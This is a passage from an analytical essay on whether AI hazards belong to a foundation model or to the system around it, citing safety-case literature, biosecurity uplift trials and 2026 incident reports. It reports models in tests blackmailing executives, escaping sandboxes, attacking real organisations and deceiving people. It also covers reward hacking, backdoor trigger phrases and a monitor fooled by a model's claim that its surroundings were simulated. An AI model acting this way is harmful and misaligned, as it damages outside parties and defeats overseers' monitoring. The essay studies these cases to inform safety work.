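Her argument is strongest for accidents. Describing the intended conditions of use doesn't stop someone from deliberately using the model in other ways unless something enforces those conditions. The hospital can enforce them by allowing access to the model only from the discharge screen and only with a patient's record open. An assistant that accepts any text from anyone has no such limit, so a stranger can ask it how to make a toxic gas, whatever the developer designed it for. The second diagram, which shows the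 model as the thing under control, is more useful for that case.

Khlaaf describes red-teaming of language models as a kind of stress testing that may uncover unknown failures and potential hazards. Her claim of intractability is therefore that nobody can complete a safety assessment without a context (reading (c)), not that tests without one reveal nothing about hazard (reading (d)).

### Safety cases without a fixed boundary

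Safety cases raise the same problem because each one depends on a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to see how people build safety cases. They write that safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power rely on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative AI and AI agents lack all three.

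Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a foundation model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on its prompts, on the documents and tools it can reach, and on how people work with it, so they conclude that nobody can assess its safety independently of the surrounding system. This is the isolation argument again, and it also covers evaluations, since a test result applies to the model together with the prompt and tools that the testers used.

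The boundary can also move after the assessment. The hospital may buy access to a model that another company maintains and can change without notice. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, but the hospital might be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers state the context, the limits of control and the assumed abilities in conditional claims, and renew the evidence whenever any of these changes.

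They also discuss how a developer without an agreed standard of correct behaviour may argue that the new system is no worse than the old one, which may never have been certified. The hospital could do this by comparing the model's sheets with the ones nurses used to write. A general-purpose assistant has no single predecessor, so its developer would need a different comparison for each job.

Feakins and colleagues are more critical of how AI developers and researchers have adopted safety cases. Safety engineers, they write, start from the system and its context, and work on the safety case from early development until the system is retired. Many safety cases for advanced AI instead consist of an argument, made once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing dangerous enough to prevent its release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions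 engineers made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

Their own example also has no particular use to start from, so they start from a loss and work backwards to the model, much as the second STPA diagram does. The top claim is that an advanced AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". To support it, they consider two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They list controls for each during development, at release and afterwards. Starting from a catastrophic loss gives the argument a definite subject, but it leaves out lesser harms such as one patient's overdose.

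Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer might handle the weapons danger. The ability comes from training data that is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human ratings to discourage dangerous answers. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. Whoever is responsible for the remaining risk then decides whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues suggest this could include accepting more sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, as a side effect of training on human ratings.

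For a developer worried about weapons, that may be worthwhile. In the hospital, a model that tends to agree might accept a pharmacist's mistaken correction instead of pointing out that it contradicts the prescription. A measure that makes one hazard less likely in the developer's analysis would then make H1 more likely in the hospital's, and the developer would not know this unless someone who knows about the pharmacist told them.

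## Can broad abilities make a model hazardous in almost every context?

An analyst who would have to repeat the hospital's work for every job a model might do could reasonably ask whether the model itself is the hazard. The argument for saying so has four steps:

1. A foundation model has abilities that nobody specified.
2. Those abilities go wherever the model goes, as long as users there can ask it for anything they like.
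3. In most of those places, somebody could use one of the abilities to do harm.
4. It therefore makes more sense to attribute the hazard to the model than to each place separately.

Different sources supply different steps of the argument, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for the first step. It defines general-purpose AI by its breadth, as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. It reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

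Bengio and colleagues do not call the model a hazard. They make no policy recommendations, and several of their contributors emphasise the surrounding system, including the senior advisers McDermid and Narayanan and the writers Kapoor and Rismani.

The third step appears in work on robots. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that could cook, clean and repair a car on request. They argue that the scope for abuse grows with a robot's range of skills, because a robot trained to follow any instruction will also follow bad ones. They still think many hazards depend on context. For example, a robot can safely turn off a building's electricity only during scheduled maintenance.

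Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to the conclusion in practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, applies thresholds that describe what a model can do. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to make new ones. Neither threshold refers to a particular product or customer.

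### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) disputes what the context argument seems to imply, that a model can't be hazardous until somebody uses it. He notes that many proposed AI rules assume a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either reworks or releases it, with most of the harm coming after release. That approach suits a faulty brake line, which poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road.

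Korzekwa gives two reasons why it fails for advanced AI. The first is that evaluations are unreliable. One of his examples comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with simulated organisms that copied themselves. Ofria wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the inputs they received there and stopped copying during the test. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues described a similar problem in language models.

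His second reason is that an AI system could do harm while its developers are still working on it, for instance by copying itself over the internet or manipulating staff. He concludes that the risk to the public begins during development.

Anthropic has since reported some mild cases of the kind he had in mind. According to its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Its own monitoring also caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. Korzekwa expected advanced AI to seek influence because influence helps with almost any goal, but Anthropic believes that in the cases from its own monitoring the model was only trying to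 finish the user's task. So there is some evidence that a model can get out of its test environment, but not that it does so from the motive he feared.

Korzekwa's argument fits the system-safety view better than it first appears. A laboratory has staff, servers and network connections, so a model under development is already part of a system that the developer can analyse. He refutes the idea that this analysis can wait until the model has a customer.

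### Access, intent and means

The most common reply to the four steps is that an ability is not yet a hazard. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus harms nobody unless someone can reach it, wants to do harm, and has the means to act on the explanation. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about an OpenAI study that compared people looking for information on biological threats with and without a language model. They wrote that a few hours of searching doesn't produce a weapon, and the study did not test whether AI could help anyone get a laboratory, materials and equipment.

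Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the help carries over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff set a goal for each task and gave safety training but no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI companies' safety classifiers were off.

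The main outcome was whether participants finished the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) finished all three. More of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, and the model users' trust in the models fell over the weeks.

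These results don't show that the models were useless. Only nine people finished, and the confidence interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

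The trial had other limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry the work through from start to finish. They used the models of mid-2025, and GPT-5, one of the newest, arrived only around the sixth week. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

Novices gain more from models when the work stays on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, begins almost exactly where the laboratory range ends, although accuracy on a screen and success at the bench are different measures. In a post published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the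 people who ran the laboratory trial notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. His novices could question such a model, but they still had to recognise when it was wrong and do the work by hand.

### What experts gain

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology could benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge a model's replies. It predicts that specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

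Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 give some support to this. The company paired each of six PhD biologists, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, with a person skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

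Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. The specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists noticed points the model did not mention, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. In Anthropic's wider testing, users who knew how to challenge the model's errors caught more of them, while others carried the errors forward.

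This evidence is weaker in some ways than the Hong trial. All eleven pairs had the model, so there was no comparison group without it, and the company was testing its own product. The task was also defensive and did not include growing any rice. Anthropic judged that neither model crossed CB-2, partly because the models rarely produced new ideas, but called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

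Other studies differ so much in method that it is hard to see a trend. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies since 2023 of whether models help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Two from 2024 found no significant benefit, and a later one reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial of how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a virus. The results were not statistically significant, and Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

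All this is good evidence about risk, because a novice is less likely to cause a disaster if most novices fail with or without a model. It supports the reply less well on hazards, because an analyst looking for them has to assume the worst about a stranger's motives and laboratory. The developer controls only one of the three conditions, which is access.

The trials are still relevant to hazard, because a model is hazardous only if it can contribute to a loss. If a trained virologist with a laboratory would do equally well without the model, giving him access doesn't contribute to the loss. The user who matters here is the one the model helps most, and we learn little about him from a trial of average novices. The expert exercises come closer to measuring how much the model helps such a user, but they are much smaller.

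Narayanan and Kapoor want assessors to count only *marginal* risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. Reflection did something like this by comparing its model with Kimi K3, an existing model, rather than with the internet. This is fair to a single developer, who should not be blamed for what people could do anyway. But if each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, every one could pass while the total risk keeps growing.

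### The comparison with computers

Narayanan and Kapoor's subtitle compares trying to make a model that can't be misused to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". A computer is at least as versatile as a model, since it can run the model along with every other program. Fraudsters and hackers depend on computers, yet engineers don't list selling computers to the public as a hazard, so versatility alone isn't enough to make something hazardous.

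That is a good argument against relying on breadth alone, but a model also supplies part of the skill. Someone who wants to break into a company's network with an ordinary computer has to write, buy or find the right program, whereas with a capable enough model he might only need to ask. The general microbiologists who kept up with specialists on rice disease got much of the expertise they lacked by asking a model.

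Books and search engines supply knowledge too, and in the Hong trial people who had only those did about as well on the main outcome as people who also had a model. So how much skill a model adds has to be measured, and it will vary by task, since a model may add a lot of skill at writing a program but little at keeping cells alive.

A model can also act without step-by-step direction if somebody connects it to tools. Korzekwa mentions the Morris worm, a program released from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1988. It spread by itself and within 24 hours had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Most people would call the worm hazardous but not a computer, even though the worm would also have been harmless on a machine with no network. The worm was useful to almost no one, and it could do damage in a large share of the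 places it reached.

A foundation model is nearly as versatile as the computer, and like the worm it already contains some of what an attacker would otherwise have to supply. But the worm could do only one thing and started as soon as it arrived, while people use most copies of a language model for tasks such as drafting letters and correcting code.

Robots would bring models closer to causing harm directly. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot whose user asks it to "clean the kitchen" without adding that it must not mix bleach and ammonia. The two produce a toxic gas, so an ordinary request could injure someone. A person who reads bad advice about cleaning products has a chance to notice the mistake before mixing them, but if a robot mixes them on its own, nobody may have that chance.

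### Narrowing the context

A third reply is that engineers can restrict the system around a model so that it can give only harmless outputs, as in Snover's system, which can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". This is true of such systems, but the objection was about deployments where users can ask for anything.

Some restrictions are only partial. Anthropic released the same weights as two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public gets Fable 5, which has classifiers that look for requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Only a small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

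This is a counterexample to the second step as stated. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but a member of the public who asks Fable 5 for help with hacking gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8 would give. The model has the same potential ability in both products, and the safeguards determine how much of it a user can reach. The two products are also a cleaner comparison than Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 in one respect, because one company deliberately put the same component in two contexts for safety.

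But narrowing a model makes it less useful to honest users. Anthropic admits that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 still block some harmless requests. A developer that narrowed the model until it could produce no harmful output would lose most of its customers, who are paying for versatility. A hospital that only wants medication sheets can accept far tighter restrictions than the company that sells it the model.

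The restrictions also have to stay in place. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that tried hard could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority. A stolen model would work without the classifiers, the account checks or the staff who look for misuse. The Therac-25's software could in principle have been stolen too, but it would have been of little use without a radiotherapy machine.

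### One per cent of a large number

The objection doesn't need to claim that a model is hazardous in "most" or "almost every" context. In an invented example, a developer's model is used in 100,000 products and services, and 99 per cent of them are harmless because of what they do or how their builders have restricted them. The remaining 1,000 are hazardous. A controller that was hazardous in half of the 20 machines that used it would produce only ten hazardous systems. The controller is far more likely to be hazardous in any given machine, but there is more to gain by improving the model.

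The 1,000 systems also share the same component. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss in any year. If the causes are unrelated, there will be about one loss a year on average. Now suppose the only cause is a single flaw in the model, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals, and attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering it in a given year. The average is the same, but almost every year would have no losses, and a year in which attackers discovered the flaw would have 1,000.

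| | Unrelated causes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per year | 1 | 1 |
| What usually happens in a year | None, one or two losses | No losses |
| Chance of ten or more losses in one year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Losses in the worst likely case | A handful | 1,000 together |

An analyst who looked at each system separately would see the same small risk in both columns. The difference appears only when the analyst considers all the systems together, which usually only the developer can do.

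Sinha and colleagues describe how this could happen with robots. Developers often build a robot's controlling model on top of a language model that someone else trained on internet text. An attacker who planted poisoned text in that training data could make a harmless-looking phrase, such as "for testing only", suppress the model's safety behaviour. Any robot built on that model might inherit the flaw, and robot makers usually can't inspect the training data. Lee and colleagues pointed out that the company that maintains a model may update it without notice. A new flaw could therefore also reach many products at about the same time.

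The numbers don't prove that the hazard belongs to the model, since a popular operating system or database could have the same figures. They do give a practical reason to look for and fix dangers in the model itself, because one correction would improve a thousand systems. But this only works for flaws the developer can remove without making the model worse for the other 99,000.

### A hazard that fits Leveson's definition

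The two sides can agree on more if they use the worst-case definition of a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. The developer of a general-purpose model has a system consisting of the model, its filters, the access rules and the people who enforce them. One possible state of that system is that anyone can reach a capable model. In the worst conditions, the people who reach it include somebody with the motive, training and equipment to use its help to kill people. The state then leads to a loss, so it is a hazard by their definition.

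The description of the hazardous state should specify what the model can do. The rule that excludes "aircraft in flight" also seems to exclude a capable model that anyone can reach, because that is exactly what many AI companies are trying to sell. But a developer can sell an assistant while avoiding the state "anyone can get expert help with making a toxic gas". With its two releases, Anthropic tried to avoid such states for hacking and biology, whether or not the classifiers are good enough.

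This gives the system-safety side its main point, that the hazard is a state of a system and requires both the ability and the access. The same model in a locked room with two trusted users does not produce that state, and a developer can remove the hazard by changing the access without changing the weights.

Those who blame the model also get much of what they wanted. The developer can record this hazard before it has any customers. Tests of the model alone become evidence about whether the hazard exists, which they could not be under reading (d). The developer also can't dismiss the hazard by pointing out that most novices failed in a laboratory in 2025. Korzekwa's concern fits as well, though here it is the model that has the access. The state "a model that can break into servers has a route to the internet" could arise during testing. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can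 restore the restrictions on copies already downloaded.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights but differ in what they expose the public to, so the model itself can't be called hazardous in every context. Still, a general-purpose model can put its developer's system in a hazardous state before anyone has built an application, so the advice to assess each application is incomplete.

People can accept this definition of a hazard and still disagree about which abilities count. A model that writes good emails and is open to everyone will also lead to a loss in the worst conditions, because one of its users will be a fraudster. If every such ability counted, the developer's list of hazards would include nearly everything the model does well, so someone still has to decide which abilities are worth withholding from honest users.

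## Does the same model stay hazardous when its surroundings change?

Not all the danger comes from strangers who want help with a toxic gas. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also found models doing harmful things that nobody had asked for, sometimes to real organisations. People who think broad abilities make a model hazardous in almost every context can cite these cases, but so can people who think hazards belong to whole systems, because most of the cases began with an unusual or faulty test.

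Researchers could find out how much of the danger lies in the model by changing its surroundings while keeping the model fixed, or by changing the model while keeping the surroundings fixed. Let p(c, e) be the share of runs in which model c does something harmful in surroundings e. If p hardly varied with e, the danger would for practical purposes lie in the model, and if it hardly varied with c, the danger would lie in the surroundings. The ranking of models by p might also differ between surroundings, and then nobody could say which model was more dangerous without specifying the surroundings.

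Like the laboratory trials with novices, these rates are better evidence about risk than about hazard, because an analyst who assumes the worst would worry about an act even if it occurred in only one run in a thousand.

### One model in many settings

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies where, as VentureBeat reported, they could read company email and act on their own. The researchers then threatened the models' goals or existence. Some models leaked secrets and some blackmailed an executive, at rates of up to 96 per cent. According to Fortune (2025), the same models would normally refuse harmful requests.

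So the surroundings mattered a great deal. Anthropic stressed that the tests had limited the models' choices. Its researchers also argued that because models from different companies behaved alike, the cause was a general risk from this kind of AI and not a quirk of one product. But we would also expect many models to behave alike in one scenario if the scenario were the main cause.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes how such experiments can mislead. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model faces being shut down, and it does nothing wrong. They adjust the details until it misbehaves, then remove the threat, and it misbehaves less often. This doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehaviour, because they had tuned every other detail with the threat present, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate.

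Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had to tune their scenarios, because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour. They tuned them on random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models to reduce the bias that tuning could introduce. The final study covered 11 scenarios and 23 models, with 628,653 runs. In one scenario, an employee asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the assistant misbehaves if it doesn't send it.

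They varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they affected whether misbehaving would serve the AI's goals, such as a conflict between those goals and the humans' or a threat to replace the AI. The other six included instructions to consult humans and the date on which the scenario was set. The team then fitted this formula to the results:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − f₁ − … − f₁₂))

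Here b is a baseline and each f is the contribution of one factor. When the team pooled several models and scenarios, each model-scenario pair kept its own b. The method therefore measures the effect of changing the surroundings, not how often each model misbehaves to begin with.

Each factor in this formula multiplies the odds. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the AI a goal, or putting it in conflict with the humans, multiplies them by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 per cent to about 14 per cent, or a rate of 50 per cent to 60. Telling a model to consult humans, or not to do things they would disapprove of, also had a large effect. For most models, the strategic factors accounted for between 30 and 70 per cent of what all 12 factors explained. Whether the act would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that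 models were not calculating the consequences.

A few sentences in the instructions can therefore change how often a model misbehaves, as the context argument would predict. But the changes were also regular, since a goal or a conflict that clearly affected a model in a scenario raised the rate 92 per cent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tendency in the models. They were measuring how a component responds as its context changes, which is part of a row in the table of Therac programs.

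The misbehaviour was often mild. The newest Claude models failed to send the email about the chips almost only when there was a conflict, and the transcripts show that they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may have been caution.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real targets. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

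In September Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. The testers had set each model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had in fact left the internet open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malware that ran on 15 outside machines, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that analyse malware. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. A later scan of about 481 million found the same four and nothing else as serious.

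Anthropic then reran the accident from the middle with one detail changed, which the Ariane board could not do. Its researchers took the record of a run, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added hints that the internet was real | About 45 per cent acted outside the exercise, the same as without the hints |
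| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the system was live | None continued by the original route, but 22 per cent looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the next step | 90 per cent stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three steps earlier | 40 per cent stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | About 69 per cent accessed the real company's site |
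| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | About 67 per cent did |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | About 23 per cent did |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm instruction from the operator | None did |

The two models responded to different things. Hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that it might be real, but hardly affected what it did next. Opus 4.7 had already described the site as real, and it usually stopped when it saw that it had no permission. When the instructions offered a way to quit without penalty, a third model, which Anthropic uses only internally, always gave up within a few steps of losing its target. So a tester would have to work out which surroundings are dangerous separately for each model.

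A model's surroundings also include its own earlier steps. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated this in its written reasoning in three cases, about 1 per cent. A reminder lost much of its effect after three more steps, and these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. This is good evidence for the isolation argument, because short tests of the same model with the same evidence would have given reassuring results.

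A weakness of the reruns is that they start partway through, when the model's context already contains a long record of its own attack. The model may simply be continuing that record.

### Several models in one setting

For the second comparison, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its released models through them. The first was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. The second was ordinary software work that a model could finish only by going beyond its sandbox, and Anthropic counted runs in which it tried to do so. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, in which the model had no honest way to finish its task and could find notes from other agents on how to carry out the attack. Anthropic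 also ran the third simulation on a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in a way that encourages *reward hacking*, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

| Model | Hacking exercise | Sandbox | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
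| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack | not reported | not reported | 38% |

The model clearly matters. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm about seven times as often as Sonnet 5. The bottom row is the best-controlled comparison, because the scenario was the same and the variant differed from the ordinary Opus 4.8 mainly in its extra training.

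The order of the models also changes from column to column. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all the replications, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. In another test, Anthropic let different models take over the original incidents just before the harmful step. Opus 5 always refrained from that step when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never refrained when it took over from the internal model. Some comparisons do hold in every column. For example, Mythos 5.1 did no worse than Mythos 5 in any of them, which makes it the closest match here to the corrected Therac program.

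These percentages depend heavily on choices the testers made. Another AI system wrote the scenarios as they unfolded and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic does not know how often the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permission, arise in ordinary use. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, its reasoning correctly described the environment as a simulation. The column of zeros is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic tested its own models in a simplified scenario, whereas OpenAI's models carried out the real attack.

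In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

OpenAI reports a more favourable comparison. It says that in its own alignment tests, Astra is less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, because an average over many tests can fall while the rate in one test rises. A customer would need to know which tests most resembled the intended use.

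In the other AISI comparison, in July 2026, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models with live internet access. The developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests about hacking, were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

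The 17 actions prove little by themselves. A model could have more of them because it had more runs, and the researchers told Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that all 19 belonged to "a few connected behaviors". It is fairer to count the runs in which anything happened:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
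|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to such actions, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 50. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing what it had set up, and later agents found and followed them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one.

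In some runs, a mistake in the task's wording also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. If Mythos 5 received more of those runs, part of the gap comes from the surroundings. But AISI notes that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in another AISI test, which looked for cheating in simulated hacking tasks with clear rules. The Decoder reported that it cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs, and that rates for the five models tested ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model. The two results don't conflict, because cheating in a simulation is different from deceiving a stranger on the internet, but a buyer who saw only one would be misled about which company's models behave better.

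If a model does nothing wrong in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate in that setting could still be nearly 3 per cent. The runs put no limit on its failure rate in other settings. OpenAI added a similar warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Blaming the isolation or the model

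Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, blamed the set-up of AISI's test. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI partly agrees, and its list of causes includes the open internet and the lack of both monitoring designed to watch the runs live and any instruction about what the agents could do online. OpenAI points out that the task did name the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

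The same facts can also be used to argue that the fault lay in the models. AISI left out the instruction because it had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, and AISI never told any agent to deceive anyone. Five of the seven models had the same freedom and took no unsanctioned action, although they may have lacked the skill.

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, through recklessness and reasoning biased towards continuing the task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. These conclusions are compatible, because an accident can be preventable in more than one way, as the loss of Ariane 5 was.

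Another way to judge the two explanations is to look at what each organisation changed afterwards. AISI cannot retrain other companies' models, so it changed only the surroundings. It is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can interrupt a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. AISI published an update on its security changes on 1 October and a post about "alignment failures" in the incident on 23 October. The post examines why Mythos 5 attacked and draws lessons about the model's behaviour and oversight.

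OpenAI also worked mainly on the model's surroundings. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. But when it released Astra, OpenAI listed malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as separate dangers to guard against. That treats the model's conduct as a danger in its own right, though the safeguard may still be a stronger barrier around the model rather than a change in how it behaves.

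Anthropic changed both the model and its surroundings. It tightened monitoring, secured its test environments and set requirements for partners. It also looked for the cause in training, and one finding is the best evidence that part of the fault lay in the model. Before release, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included a few exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The training for the other left them out and also discouraged unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

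It now says that removing the exercises was probably a mistake. To check, its researchers resumed training from a midway point with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Both faced the same scenarios, so the difference came from the training.

Repairs are only weak evidence about blame, because organisations repair what they are able to change. The model and its surroundings are also harder to separate than the design of these comparisons suggests. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

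## Do laws and company rules place the hazard in the model or in its use?

Researchers can leave open whether an accident came from the model or from its surroundings, but lawmakers can't, because a law has to assign duties to somebody and specify when they begin. Most AI rules refer to risks rather than hazards, so the easiest way to see where they locate the danger is to look at what triggers a duty. The trigger may be a fact about the model, such as a test result, or about its use, such as its sale to hospitals.

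### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 starts from a position close to Leveson's. Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, describes models as "essential components of AI systems" that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act regulates systems mostly by use. A program that screens job applicants counts as high-risk because of its purpose, whatever technique its developers chose.

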